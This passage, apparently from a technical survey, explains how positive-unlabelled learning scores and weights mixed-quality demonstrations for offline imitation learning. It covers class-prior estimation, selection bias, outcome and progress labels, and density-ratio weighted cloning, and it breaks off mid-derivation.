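In the original maze, the group containing only forward steps gives 12/60 = 0.2. Adding sideways steps gives 36/100, and adding everything gives 1. The scores don't need to be accurate probabilities, as long as the highest-scoring group is almost entirely good. If it isn't, the estimate is too high by (1−η) times the fraction of all bad data that falls in the group, divided by the fraction of all good data that does. In the overlapping maze, this error is 0.8 × 10/60, or about 0.13.

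The penalty stops the method from relying on a handful of examples. Apart from a factor slightly above 1, it is

$$\frac{1}{q_C}\left(\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\delta)}{2n_U}}+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\delta)}{2n_C}}\right),$$

where n_C and n_U count the held-out examples and δ is the accepted chance of error. With 1,000 clean pairs, 100,000 unlabelled ones and δ = 0.1, the penalty is 0.08 for a group that holds 60% of the clean pairs and 0.95 for one that holds 5%. If the pairs come from 10 clean runs and 1,000 unlabelled ones, and each run counts as only one example, the penalty for the larger group rises to about 0.8. An estimate of 0.2 with that much uncertainty is nearly useless.

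A poor discriminator also raises the estimate. If its scores are random, equal shares of C and U fall above every threshold, so the ratio is always 1 and all of U appears good. The estimates therefore depend on training, and Garg and colleagues found that they became much worse as the network memorised unlabelled examples as bad.

To counter this, they alternate between estimating and training. After each estimate, they drop that share of U from the top of the ranking, train the discriminator for one more pass, treating the rest as bad, and estimate again. The table gives the absolute errors in their experiments when half of the unlabelled data were positive.

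| Data and network | Kernel method | Best Bin, once | Best Bin, alternating |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs, ResNet | 0.168 | 0.091 | 0.026 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs, simple network | 0.168 | 0.177 | 0.225 |
| Dogs and cats, ResNet | 0.331 | 0.176 | 0.078 |
| Handwritten digits, simple network | 0.029 | 0.032 | 0.024 |
| Film reviews, BERT | not tested | 0.011 | 0.008 |

The middle column makes the single estimate look better than it would in practice, because the experimenters used fully labelled data to decide when to stop training, which an imitation learner couldn't do. The alternating version doesn't need that data and is usually more accurate than the single estimate, but it was less accurate with a simple network on the photographs. It also can't remove the error from overlap. In the overlapping maze, no group of moves has a ratio below 1/3, however good the discriminator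 is.

Older methods fail more easily. Elkan and Noto's estimator, for example, is exact only when good and bad examples never overlap, so sideways steps would make it inaccurate even in the original maze. *Positive-Unlabeled Preference Optimization For Chest X-ray Report Generation* (2026) still uses Best Bin Estimation to get the proportion its training method needs.

### Information that resolves the overlap

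Zhu and colleagues show that the estimate can be fixed if we know the highest probability, s, that any behaviour in some set A is good. The corrected estimate is s times the smallest u/c ratio within A. For example, if we know that 60% of forward steps in U come from good walkers, multiplying 0.6 by the u/c ratio for forward steps, 1/3, gives the true value of 0.2.

Their algorithm applies this idea to any existing estimator. It keeps each forward step in U with probability 0.6 and keeps all other moves, which leaves 92% of U. Forward steps make up 13% of what is left, so an estimator that assumes no overlap returns 0.217. Multiplying by 0.92 gives the true share, 0.2. A guess that is too high, such as 0.8 instead of 0.6, gives 0.27, which is still closer to 0.2 than the uncorrected estimate of 1/3. Guessing too low is riskier because it can underestimate the share. For example, 0.4 gives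 0.13.

A different kind of feedback can work without a clean set. In *Imitation Learning from Vague Feedback*, Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2023) suppose that an annotator compares demonstrations in pairs and can recognise only large differences in quality. If one demonstration is expert and the other isn't, the annotator puts the expert one in a better pool and the other in a worse pool. If both are expert or neither is, the annotator assigns them at random.

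Let η be the expert share before sorting. The better pool is then 2η − η² expert and the worse pool η². At η = 0.2, these shares are 36% and 4%. Neither pool is clean, but a weighted difference of the two distributions recovers the expert's:

$$p_{\text{expert}} = \frac{1+\eta}{2\eta}\,p_{\text{better}} - \frac{1-\eta}{2\eta}\,p_{\text{worse}}.$$

At η = 0.2, this is three times the better pool minus twice the worse one. The expert shares give 3 × 36% − 2 × 4% = 100%, and the non-expert parts cancel. Subtraction causes overfitting, so Cai and colleagues move the negative term to the other side and train the policy so that its behaviour, mixed with the worse pool, matches the better pool. The method uses adversarial imitation learning, where the learner practises in a simulator, so it isn't offline.

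When η is unknown, they treat the better pool as a mixture of the worse pool and pure expert data. The worse pool's share of that mixture is β = (1−η)/(1+η), so any of the estimators above can estimate β, which gives η = (1−β)/(1+β). They chose this over treating the worse pool as the mixture because the estimators tend to overshoot, which makes η slightly too low with this method but would make it too high with the other.

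The overlapping maze suggests a stronger reason for their choice. Their method needs some behaviour that experts never show, and in this maze good walkers never step back. The ratio of the two pools for backward steps therefore gives β = 2/3 and the correct η of 0.2. The alternative method needs some behaviour that only experts show. This maze has none, so that method would give an η of 0.6. In real demonstrations, mistakes that no expert makes are probably easier to find than good actions that no novice takes.

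The experiments used 100 demonstrations from one expert and two weaker policies in each of four simulated robot tasks, with expert shares from 10% to 50%. These are the average returns at 10%, the hardest setting:

| Task | Better pool, uncorrected | Known η | Estimated, Best Bin | Estimated, kernel | Expert data only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 862 | 923 | 893 | 902 | 1,195 |
| Hopper | 2,890 | 2,968 | 3,305 | 2,829 | 3,205 |
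| Swimmer | 75 | 99 | 90 | 93 | 100 |
| Walker2d | 2,884 | 3,343 | 3,365 | 3,468 | 3,470 |

The correction helps in almost every case, but knowing the true η gives no consistent advantage over estimating it. Cai and colleagues attribute the method's success to accurate estimates. In their HalfCheetah plots, its estimates are only slightly below the true share, while those from the alternative method are far above it. But the returns alone are too noisy to show how accurate the estimate of η has to be.

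They also report that the method kept at least 96% of its performance when they added errors of up to 5% to η. But they tested this only at η = 0.5, where errors in η affect the result less than at low values. Using 0.55 instead of 0.5 makes the recovered "expert" distribution about 5% non-expert, while the same error of 0.05 at η = 0.1 makes it 30% non-expert.

### What a wrong value does to the scores

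With a clean set and unlimited data, a discriminator trained with an assumed value η̂ gives each pair the score η̂c/u, capped at 1. A wrong η̂ multiplies every uncapped score by the same factor. Whether this matters depends on how the scores are used.

A filter with a fixed threshold works less well when η̂ is either too low or too high. In the overlapping maze, a filter with a threshold of 0.5 keeps nothing if η̂ is 0.1. If η̂ is the true value of 0.2, it keeps the forward steps, 60% of which come from good walkers. If η̂ is 1/3, it also keeps the sideways steps, and the share of kept steps that come from good walkers falls to 45%.

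Weighted cloning can be much less sensitive to η̂. If the weights are proportional to the scores, the common factor cancels, and the cloned policy goes forward 60% of the time whether η̂ is 0.1, 0.2 or 1/3 (ignoring backward steps, which score zero). Above 1/3, the score of forward steps stays capped at 1 while the score of sideways steps keeps rising. The policy goes forward and sideways equally often at η̂ = 0.5, and goes sideways 55% of the time from 0.6 upwards.

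Some methods instead use the odds d/(1−d) as weights, which are very sensitive to η̂. A forward step weighs 3 times as much as a sideways step at η̂ = 0.2 and 9 times as much at 0.3, and the ratio grows without bound as η̂ approaches 1/3. If η̂ is too high, the policy puts too much probability on stepping forward.

With finite data, a wrong value also affects the training itself, as the experiments of Kiryo and colleagues showed.

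### How imitation researchers choose η

Imitation researchers mostly set η by hand. *A Simple Solution for Offline Imitation from Observations and Examples* (Yan, Schwing and Wang, 2023) uses 0.2 in every experiment. Yang and Pajarinen use 0.5 to judge which goals a robot can reach, and explain that they would rather accept some unreachable goals than miss reachable ones.

| Study and data | Value used | Actual good share | What η affects |
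|---|---|---|---|
| Yan and colleagues, 200 expert runs | 0.2 | about 17% of steps | which runs count as failures |
| Yan and colleagues, 40 expert runs | 0.2 | about 4% of steps | which runs count as failures |
| Yan and colleagues, point maze | 0.2 | 25% | which runs count as failures |
| Yang and Pajarinen | 0.5 | unknown | how often training uses each goal |
| Cai and colleagues | known or estimated | 10% to 50% | the expert distribution itself |

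Yan and colleagues report that their results are not sensitive to η, but good performance with a value five times too high is only weak evidence for this, given their procedure. A discriminator trained with the non-negative PU loss ranks the runs in U, and the lowest 80% are assumed to be failures. A second discriminator then learns to separate these from the clean set with an ordinary loss that doesn't contain η, and only its scores affect the cloning weights. So η can affect the weights only by changing the ranking of runs, which it should hardly do.

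They also use η in the second discriminator when the expert has a different body from the learner, such as an ant-shaped robot with a crippled leg. Their sensitivity test didn't cover that case. In four of the test's six tasks, the bad runs also came from a random policy, which is easy to tell apart from an expert. In a comparison of their method's design choices, the particular PU technique mattered least, though dropping PU learning entirely hurt performance noticeably in some tasks.

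Yang and Pajarinen's design limits the damage in another way. Their classifier has a single input, so η can't change the order of the goals as long as the score rises with that input. They also sample goals in proportion to e raised to the score, which lies between 0 and 1, so no goal can get more than about 2.7 times the weight of another.

These results support the claim that η matters little for methods that rank the data or compress the scores, but not for methods that use a fixed threshold or odds. A convincing test would put η in the discriminator that produces the final weights, use bad demonstrators who often act well, and try values of η from the true share to above the maximal proportion.

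A practitioner can also build a filter without estimating η. Blanchard and colleagues prove that, among rules that reject at most a chosen share of clean examples, the one that rejects the most unlabelled examples also rejects the most bad ones. A practitioner can therefore choose to reject at most, for example, 5% of good behaviour and set the threshold on held-out clean data. This limits how much good data the filter rejects, but not how much bad data it accepts.

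If someone can judge whole runs, checking a random sample of U is simpler than using any of these estimators, and overlap between individual moves doesn't affect the result. If 10 of 50 randomly chosen runs are good, the estimated share is 20%, plus or minus about 11 percentage points. This margin is close to the overlap error in the maze, but checking 200 runs would halve it, whereas more unlabelled data doesn't reduce the overlap error. The share of runs must then be converted to a share of steps, because the loss is calculated over steps. If good runs take 50 steps and bad ones take 100, the 20% of runs that are good contain only 11% of the steps.

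## Resembling the clean set and acting well are different things

The PU loss treats a pair as good if a good demonstrator produced it, and the corrected score estimates the probability of that. People who use the score often want to know something else. A quality score can have three meanings:

- *Resemblance*: the pair is more common in the clean data than in the unlabelled data.
- *Correctness*: the action is a good choice in its state.
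- *Outcome*: the action leads to a good result.

PU methods estimate how closely data resembles the clean set, but their scores are easily misread as measures of correctness. In *How to Mitigate the Distribution Shift Problem in Robotics Control*, Yoon and Seo (2026) train a discriminator to tell expert state-action pairs from supplementary ones of unknown quality, and describe its output as an estimate of "optimality". By their formula, the ideal output depends only on how often a pair occurs in each dataset. They add the supplementary data to cover states that experts don't visit, yet in those states the ideal output is zero for every action.

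The density ratio splits into two factors:

$$\frac{c(s,a)}{u(s,a)} = \frac{c(s)}{u(s)}\times\frac{c(a\mid s)}{u(a\mid s)}.$$

The state factor measures how much more time clean runs spend in the state. The action factor, the only one that concerns the choice itself, measures how much more often clean demonstrators choose the action in that state.

Suppose clean walkers spend 20% of their steps at a junction on the main route and 0.1% in a side room, while the unlabelled data have 8% and 5%. In both places, clean walkers choose the right direction 95% of the time and unlabelled walkers 50%. With η = 0.2, the scores are:

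| Place and direction | State factor | Action factor | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main route, right | 2.5 | 1.9 | 0.95 |
| Main route, wrong | 2.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Side room, right | 0.02 | 1.9 | 0.008 |
| Side room, wrong | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.0004 |

The wrong turn on the main route scores over six times as high as the right way out of the side room, so a filter with one threshold for all states can't keep the second without also keeping the first. Weighted cloning can handle this because all actions in a state share the same state factor, and the ideal policy still goes the right way 95% of the time in both places. But the side room has so little total weight that a network may barely fit it.

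### Three cases where the meanings differ

If no clean run ever enters the side room, every action there has an ideal score of zero, even a skilful recovery that leads back out. *How to Leverage Diverse Demonstrations in Offline Imitation Learning* (Yue, Liu and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the effect in a maze of four rooms, with one expert run from one starting point. Policies that weight data by its resemblance to that run can't recover when they start somewhere else.

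One of the main reasons for using U was to teach the policy to leave a room that good walkers never enter, but even ideal scores wouldn't do this. Weighted cloning multiplies each pair's frequency u by its ideal score ηc/u, which leaves ηc, so it learns the same policy as cloning an unlimited clean set. That would reduce the errors that come from having only ten clean runs, but an unlimited clean set would still have no examples from that room.

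The clean set may show only one of two good styles. Suppose walkers can pass an obstacle equally well on the left or the right, but everyone who recorded the clean set went left. Passing on the right then scores zero, like a mistake. This does little harm to a policy that can always go left, but it wastes the right-hand runs. It does more harm in a method like Yan and colleagues', which uses low-scoring runs as examples of failure.

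The ideal score for a wrong action in a familiar state is correctly low, but a trained discriminator may score it too high. The state is often an image or a long list of measurements, while the action is only a few numbers, so the discriminator can often tell clean data from the rest by recognising places that clean runs visit. If it learned only the state factor, both directions at the main junction would score 0.2 × 2.5 = 0.5.

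### How selection enters the score

The labelled-at-random assumption can now be stated formally. Let e(s,a) be the probability that a good pair enters the clean set. Bekker, Robberechts and Davis (2018), in *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption*, call this the *propensity score*. The assumption is that it is the same for all good pairs:

$$\Pr(\text{selected}\mid \text{good}, s, a) = \Pr(\text{selected}\mid \text{good}).$$

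They also define two weaker conditions. Under "selected at random", the probability of selection may depend on recorded attributes of the example, such as who made the recording. Under "selected not at random", it may also depend on how likely an identical example is to be good, as when a reviewer approves only the most obviously good runs.

To see what a varying e does, let g be the frequency of a pair among all good behaviour and q the probability that an occurrence in U is good, so that q = ηg/u. The clean set contains each good pair in proportion to e, which gives c = eg/ē, where ē is the average of e over good behaviour. Substituting this into the corrected score gives

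$$\eta\,\frac{c(s,a)}{u(s,a)} = \frac{e(s,a)}{\bar e}\; q(s,a).$$

The score is the quantity we want multiplied by the relative chance of selection. *AUC Maximization from Biased Positive-unlabeled Data with Confidence* (Kumagai, Iwata and colleagues, 2026) gives the same relation for labelled examples drawn from a single pool: the probability that an example is labelled is e times the probability that it is good.

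In another version of the obstacle example, a few clean walkers do go right. A fifth of the moves in U are good, and good walkers split evenly between left and right. Bad walkers go left 10% of the time, right 10% and back 80%. In the clean set, however, 90% of moves go left and 10% go right.

| Move | Unlabelled data | True chance of being good | Relative chance of selection | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
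| Left | 18% | 0.56 | 1.8 | 1.00 |
| Right | 18% | 0.56 | 0.2 | 0.11 |
| Back | 64% | 0 | – | 0 |

Left and right are equally likely to be good, but left scores nine times as high as right. Nobody can detect this mistake from the data, because they would fit equally well if selection were random, good walkers went left 90% of the time, and bad walkers went right 20% of the time and never went left. Bekker and colleagues explain that, in general, if e can take any value for any example, nobody can tell whether an example is unlabelled because it is bad or because it had little chance of selection.

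The recovery, the way out of the side room, also fits the formula, and it scores zero under either definition of "good". If "good" means "made by a good demonstrator", the recovery isn't good, so the score is accurate but unhelpful. If "good" means "right for its state", the recovery is good but has e = 0, so the assumption fails.

Selection bias does little harm to a ranking if the chance of selection, e, rises with the probability of being good, q, because their product then rises too. *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data with a Selection Bias* (Kato, Teshima and Honda, 2019) builds a method on this idea, and its scores keep the right order under mild assumptions. The method suits a clean set chosen by a reviewer who prefers clear successes. It doesn't help with the two styles, which are equally good but have different chances of selection.

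### Early and late parts of a run

Xu and colleagues describe a case where selection depends only on time. The clean set contains the last parts of expert runs, and the unlabelled set contains the first parts of expert runs together with bad runs. This could happen if an expert takes over the controls only to finish each task.

Suppose there are 200 expert runs of 100 steps each. The second half of each run goes into C, and the first half goes into U, along with 800 bad runs of 50 steps each. Expert steps then make up a fifth of U, but they are all in parts of the maze where C has no data, so their ideal score is zero, the same as for the bad steps around them.

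If a few bad runs reach the second half of the maze, their steps there are the only ones in U that can score above zero, so some bad steps rank above every expert step in U. If no bad run reaches the second half, u/c is zero throughout it, and the estimators of η return zero instead of 0.2.

Xu and colleagues respond by giving the discriminator an extra input, log π(a|s), the log-probability of the action under the current policy. They argue that a good policy gives expert actions high probability, so this input helps the discriminator recognise them. But for any fixed policy, log π(a|s) is a function of the state and action, which the discriminator already receives, so it adds no information and leaves the ideal score unchanged.

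The extra input can still change how a real network generalises. The discriminator might learn from late states that clean actions are the ones the policy prefers, then apply this rule to early states. This works only if the policy already prefers expert actions in early states, and C contains no examples of those. If the policy learns them from U, the expert action might still be the most common choice when the mistakes in the bad runs vary, but a mistake shared by all the bad runs would outnumber it by four to one.

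Their experiments don't settle the question because expert runs went into C or U whole, so every clean set covered its task from start to finish.

### When the outcome decides what is clean

Labelling demonstrations by their results seems to avoid these problems, but it gives many decisions a single label. Zhao and colleagues used this method on intensive-care records of patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Their clean set comes from 6,630 patients who fully recovered, and their noisy set from 3,573 who deteriorated or died. Each step in a record lasts four hours and contains one of 25 medication actions. The average record has about 13 steps, so each label covers roughly two days of decisions.

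Patients may recover because they had better treatment or because they were less ill to begin with. The invented figures below show how this can make a score misleading. An intensive treatment works better than the standard one for both mild and severe cases, but doctors give it mostly to severe ones. The last column compares how often each row occurs among patients who recovered and among those who did not.

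| Patients | Treatment | Recovered | Did not recover | Recovery rate | Density ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | standard | 630 | 70 | 90% | 3.3 |
| Mild | intensive | 95 | 5 | 95% | 7.1 |
| Severe | standard | 30 | 70 | 30% | 0.16 |
| Severe | intensive | 120 | 180 | 40% | 0.25 |
| All | standard | 660 | 140 | 83% | 1.8 |
| All | intensive | 215 | 185 | 54% | 0.43 |

If the state doesn't record severity, the learner has only the last two rows, and the better treatment gets the lower score. A policy that copied the recovered patients' records would choose intensive treatment for 25% of patients, while the doctors chose it for 33%.

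If the state fully records severity, the better treatment scores higher within each severity group. But the worse treatment for a mild case still scores 13 times as high as the better treatment for a severe one, so a filter would discard most of the evidence on treating severe illness.

Weighted cloning avoids that comparison between groups, but the labels improve it only slightly. Among recovered patients, each treatment's frequency is its original frequency multiplied by its recovery rate, then rescaled. For severe cases, this raises intensive treatment only from 75% to 80%.

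The states in Zhao and colleagues' data include physiological measurements and earlier medication, so they reflect at least part of how ill each patient was. Any severity they miss can distort the treatments' scores. The main test on these records can't show how much, because it measures how well a policy predicts the actions in held-out clean records. A policy could do well on it by learning what doctors give to patients who are likely to recover anyway. A more useful check would compare treatments among patients who were equally ill on admission.

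Outcome labels also violate a more basic assumption of PU learning, that bad examples never enter the clean set. If a patient recovers despite a wrong dose, that dose counts as clean.

### Correcting for how the clean set was chosen

Researchers have proposed several ways round these problems. If e is known, reweighting the clean examples removes the bias. For any quantity f, such as a loss,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{good}}[f] = \mathbb{E}_{C}\left[\frac{\bar e}{e(s,a)}\,f\right],$$

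so the corrected PU loss needs only this weight inside each clean average. In the obstacle example, the weights are 1/1.8 for left and 1/0.2 for right, which restores the even split. But each right-hand move now counts nine times as much as a left-hand one. If the clean set has only one run that goes right, the result depends heavily on that run.

Bekker and colleagues derive an equivalent rule for labelled examples that come from the same pool as the unlabelled ones. A labelled example with e = 0.25 represents four good examples, three of which remain unlabelled. The rule therefore counts it as four good examples and minus three bad ones, which cancels the loss from treating the three unlabelled examples as bad.

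Errors in estimating e cause bias only on good examples, and underestimates cause more bias than overestimates. The bias is proportional to 1 − e/ê, where ê is the estimate. If e is 0.5, this factor is −1 for an estimate of 0.25 and 0.5 for an estimate of 1.

When e is unknown, Bekker and colleagues assume that it depends on fewer attributes than the classifier uses. Suppose selection depends only on who made the recording. Each person's recordings then form a group in which selection is random, and ordinary PU learning works within that group, given the usual assumptions for identifying η. Small groups waste data, so their practical algorithm instead learns e and the classifier f together. It repeatedly estimates the probability that each unlabelled example is good,

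$$\frac{f(1-e)}{1-fe},$$

and retrains both models on the results. If an example looks 50% likely to be good but would have had an 80% chance of selection if it were, this probability falls to 17%.

Bekker and colleagues tested the algorithm on eight datasets of text, images and tables. They added artificial attributes to each dataset to control selection, with e between 0.2 and 0.8. The algorithm ranked examples significantly better than two methods that assume random selection, including the kernel method of Ramaswamy and colleagues. Treating all unlabelled examples as bad also sometimes beat those two methods. The researchers explain that a method that targets the right number of positives but labels the wrong examples as positive produces both false positives and false negatives.

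This was a favourable test, because the algorithm was given the attributes that controlled selection and every good example had at least a 20% chance of being chosen. With demonstrations, the attributes might be known if different people or sites contributed different amounts of clean data. They are harder to identify if a reviewer picked runs that looked right. Kumagai and colleagues also point out that algorithms of this type are not guaranteed to find the true classifier.

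Their alternative is to have whoever labels an example as good also state the probability that it is good. Dividing the estimated probability of selection by the stated probability gives e. For ranking, the stated probabilities don't have to be accurate, as long as they put the examples in the right order. A reviewer could provide such ratings for ten clean runs with fairly little effort.

*Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data with Arbitrary Positive Shift* (2020) allows the clean examples to differ from the target's good examples in any way, but it needs a second unlabelled set. In its tests on handwritten digits, the good examples in this second set had the same bias as the clean ones.

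Reweighting can't help where e is zero, because the clean set has no examples there to reweight. This is true of the recovery, of the missing style when nobody in C went right, and of the early halves of expert runs. Reweighting also can't remove bad treatments from a clean set of recovered patients.

### Scoring actions by the states they lead to

Yue and colleagues avoid comparing actions with clean actions. In an unfamiliar state, they assume, an action that leads back to a state in the clean data is better than a random one. Their method has three steps:

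1. Train a discriminator on states alone, without actions, and use it to find states in U that resemble clean ones.
2. Select the K actions that came before each such state.
3. Clone the selected actions only in states that the clean data don't cover. Elsewhere, use ordinary weighted cloning.

This handles the recovery because the walker who gets out of the side room reaches the main route, and the steps before then become training data. It also handles the early halves of expert runs, provided they end in a state resembling the start of the clean halves. With K = 50, the method would select all 50 early steps.

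The third step deals with wrong actions in familiar states. If a walker turns into the side room and comes back within K steps, the wrong turn has led to a clean state, so it is selected too. The method ignores this turn because the walker made it on the main route, where the clean data already show what to do. When Yue and colleagues removed this rule, training became unstable and ineffective.

The rule doesn't help inside the side room. Suppose the walker goes five cells deeper before turning round. With a large K, the selected data contain both the steps in and the steps out. The steps out get more weight because more of the later clean states fall within K steps of them. If K is 20 and the walker stays on the main route afterwards, the data include the outward step from the room's first cell 20 times and the inward step 10 times, so from that cell the policy leaves with probability two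 thirds. In the experiments, performance rose with K at first and then levelled off, so this confusion apparently did little harm there.

The theory covers a simpler situation, in which the world is deterministic, the expert is optimal and a single action leads back to the expert's states. Apart from constant factors, the expected shortfall from the expert's return is then at most

$$\frac{|S|\,H}{n_C+n_R} + (\delta+1)\sqrt{\frac{|S|}{n_C}},$$

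where |S| is the number of states, H the length of the task, n_C the number of clean runs and n_R the number of recorded returns. Cloning the clean set alone has a bound of order |S|H/n_C. With many recorded returns, the first term vanishes, and so does the direct dependence on length. However, δ is the largest difference between the expert's returns from different starting states, and this can itself grow with H.

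The experiments used 1 to 25 clean runs and 1,000 poor ones. Scores range from 0 for a random policy to 100 for an expert.

| Task | Clean only | All data | Xu and colleagues | Yue and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, walking | −15.6 | 31.4 | 23.4 | 62.7 |
| Hopper | 16.7 | 7.7 | 78.3 | 68.9 |
| Ant in a small maze | 3.6 | 3.6 | 22.0 | 72.3 |
| Ant in a large maze | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 39.8 |
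| Hammering with a robot hand | 4.5 | 0.2 | 14.6 | 51.0 |
| Lifting an object, from images | 48.5 | 28.9 | 46.6 | 90.4 |

The method did best on 20 of 21 tasks, all except hopper. Each result is an average of only three training runs, but many of the gaps are far larger than the variation between runs. Performance fell when Yue and colleagues replaced the selected actions with all the poor data, so the advantage depended on the selection. Recoveries are especially valuable when the clean set is very small, so the gain may be smaller where the clean runs cover more states.

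The method depends on the unlabelled runs reaching states that resemble clean ones, and Yue and colleagues acknowledge that sometimes only an expert can reach them. It also credits an action for whatever followed it. In the hospital records, a treatment would score well if the patient soon looked like one who was recovering, which happens more often with patients who were less ill to begin with.

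### Scoring by task progress

A progress score measures how much closer to completion the task is shortly after an action. *SARM* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2025) applied this to a two-armed robot folding T-shirts. Annotators divided 700 demonstrations into stages such as flattening and folding. Each stage counts for a share of total progress equal to its average share of the time, and progress rises evenly within it. If picking up the shirt takes 10% of the time on average and flattening takes 50%, a demonstration halfway through flattening is at 0.35, however long the demonstrator took to get there.

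A model learns to predict this number from camera images and the robot's joint positions. Every action sequence in the full, mostly unannotated dataset then gets a cloning weight based on the predicted gain in progress. The weight is 0 if progress falls, 1 if the gain exceeds a threshold, and usually between 0 and 1 for smaller gains.

Chen and colleagues trained four policies from the same pretrained robot model, using 200 hours of demonstrations or a subset of them. The table shows successes in 12 trials.

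| Training data | From a flat shirt | From a crumpled shirt |
|---|---|---|
| All, equal weights | 1 | 0 |
| Only runs under two minutes | 7 | 0 |
| All, weighted by an earlier progress model | 6 | 3 |
| All, weighted by SARM | 10 | 8 |

With so few trials, the difference between 10 and 7 could easily be chance, but the difference between 8 and 0 almost certainly isn't. The duration filter is a form of outcome labelling, and its failure on crumpled shirts may have a similar cause to the hospital problem. Badly crumpled shirts take longer to fold, so the filter may have removed the demonstrations that showed how to deal with them. Chen and colleagues say the filter failed because duration can't identify the demonstrations that require careful judgement, such as deciding when a shirt is flat enough.

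A progress score compares each state with one shortly after it, so it penalises an action less for a hard start than a single label for the whole run would. It can reward recoveries and alternative styles that no clean run contains, as long as the model detects the progress. It can also penalise a wrong action in a familiar state.

The method then depends on the progress model, which can fail in ways that good demonstrations don't reveal. Chen and colleagues trained it partly on clips played backwards, to show it what losing progress looks like. Without these clips, its error on held-out demonstrations was about the same (0.008 instead of 0.009). But it correctly classified only 30 of 36 real robot runs as successes, partial successes or failures, instead of 35, because it overestimated progress in runs that went wrong.

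The method has other weaknesses. The training labels assume that progress rises evenly with time within a stage, so they count fumbling with the shirt as progress, and the model has to average out this error over many demonstrations. The annotators also discarded runs that missed even one prescribed stage, which would exclude a good style that skips one. A necessary step backwards, such as unfolding a badly folded sleeve, gets a weight of zero if the gain appears only later.

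## Cloning all the data with weights from a discriminator

*Theoretical Analysis of Offline Imitation With Supplementary Dataset* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2023) begins with what goes wrong when every pair counts equally, which helps explain what the weights in weighted cloning have to fix.

### The cost of equal weights

Suppose a task lasts H steps, with a reward of at most 1 per step. Let V_C be the average return of the clean demonstrators, V_U that of the others, N the total number of runs and ρ the clean set's share of them. (Li and colleagues write η for this share, but it isn't the class prior.) If a policy clones all the runs with equal weights, its expected shortfall from the clean demonstrators is at most, apart from constant factors,

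$$(1-\rho)\,(V_C - V_U) + \frac{|S|\,H^2 \ln N}{N},$$

where |S| is the number of states. The fraction is sampling error, which shrinks as people record more runs. The gap (1−ρ)(V_C − V_U) doesn't shrink. With enough data, cloning reproduces how often each action occurred in each state at each step, so the policy earns the average return of everybody who contributed. If clean walkers always reach the exit, the others reach it 70% of the time, and 10 of 1,010 runs are clean, the policy ends up almost 30 percentage points short.

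Cloning the clean set alone has no permanent gap, but its sampling error is of order |S|H²/N_C, and N_C is only 10. Equal weights are therefore better when the other demonstrators are nearly as good, or when the clean set is so small that its sampling error exceeds the gap.

Wrong actions don't do the same damage everywhere. For a clean demonstrator who always takes the same action in a given state, the standard argument bounds the shortfall by

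$$H\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_{s\sim \text{clean, step } h}\left[1-\pi_h(\text{right action}\mid s)\right].$$

The average covers only states that clean demonstrators reach, including those that the ten recorded runs missed. A policy that always acts correctly in these states never leaves them, so its behaviour elsewhere makes no difference. Recorded wrong turns are therefore harmful on the main route but not in a room that no clean walker enters. If the other demonstrators never visit the clean demonstrators' states, Li and colleagues' bound is the same as for the clean set alone.

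Harmless data can still be useful. The factor H comes from assuming that any departure from the right action causes the largest possible loss, as if no policy ever recovered, so the bound doesn't reflect the benefit of a recorded way out of the side room. Yoon and Seo found that such data can help a lot. They added random noise to a robot's state while the trained policy was running. On the simulated one-legged hopper, plain cloning and their weighted method scored about the same without noise (95.0 and 94.5), but 10.5 and 62.2 with the strongest noise. Leaving a random policy's recordings out of the extra data lowered the weighted method's score from 62.2 to 55.5. On the four-legged ant, the same change lowered the score from 38.7 to 22.2.

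Li and colleagues tested equal weights on four simulated walking robots, with a single clean run for each. They used two kinds of unlabelled data:

- In the *noisy-expert* test, U contained ten more expert runs and five noisy runs in which random actions replaced the expert's.
- In the *full-replay* test, U contained about a million steps from the training of a learning agent, which soon reached expert level.

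On a scale from 0 for a random policy to 100 for the expert, cloning the clean run alone scored 38. Equal weights scored 35 in the noisy-expert test and 92 in the full-replay test. Results in the noisy-expert test varied widely between robots. Equal weights raised the return on HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, from 931 to 5,561, but lowered it on the hopper from 2,468 to 558. Li and colleagues point out that the noisy and good runs shared more states on the hopper, and their theory predicts harm when this overlap is greater.

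### Weights equal to the density ratio

Suppose each pair's weight were its frequency in the clean data divided by its frequency p in the pooled data. Multiplying p by this weight gives the clean frequency, so the policy would learn as if clean demonstrators had recorded everything. Li and colleagues estimate the weight in three steps:

1. Train an ordinary discriminator, labelling the clean set 1 and the pool of C and U 0.
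2. Convert its output n into n/(1−n). The ideal output is c/(c+p), so this gives the density ratio c/p. (Li and colleagues write c for the output, which here stands for the clean frequency.)
3. Clone the pool with these weights.

Li, Xu and colleagues call the method ISW-BC, for importance-sampling-weighted behavioural cloning, in the later conference version, *Imitation Learning from Imperfection*. It needs no estimate of the class prior, because the weights are the odds of an uncorrected score. The ideal weights cannot exceed 1/ρ, because the pool includes the clean set. For 10 clean runs among 1,010 of equal length, that limit is 101.

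### Why a perfect fit gains nothing

Li and colleagues prove that the method can gain nothing from U. If the discriminator is a lookup table with a separate entry for every pair, the best entries give each pair a weight equal to its recorded clean frequency divided by its recorded pooled frequency. Cloning the pooled data multiplies this weight by the pooled frequency, which leaves only the clean frequency. The method therefore learns exactly the same policy as it would from the ten clean runs alone, however large U is. Even an excellent step gets a weight of zero if it was taken at a spot that none of those runs crossed.

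So any gain over the clean set has to come from generalisation. The discriminator must give some weight to pairs that resemble clean ones but occur only in U. Fitting the training labels perfectly, the usual aim in training a classifier, removes that gain.

To find out when generalisation works, Li and colleagues studied a discriminator that computes a weighted sum of features φ(s,a), with weights θ, and squashes it into a number between 0 and 1. They assume that some θ̄ gives positive sums to all clean pairs and all good pairs in U, and negative sums to all bad pairs. This assumption is called *linear separability*. It isn't enough by itself, because training labels the good pairs in U as 0 and so arrives at a different θ*. They prove that θ* still ranks every good pair above every bad one if

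$$\sqrt{\frac{2\left(L(\bar\theta)-L(\theta^{*})\right)}{\tau}} \;<\; \frac{\Delta(\bar\theta)}{\ell}.$$

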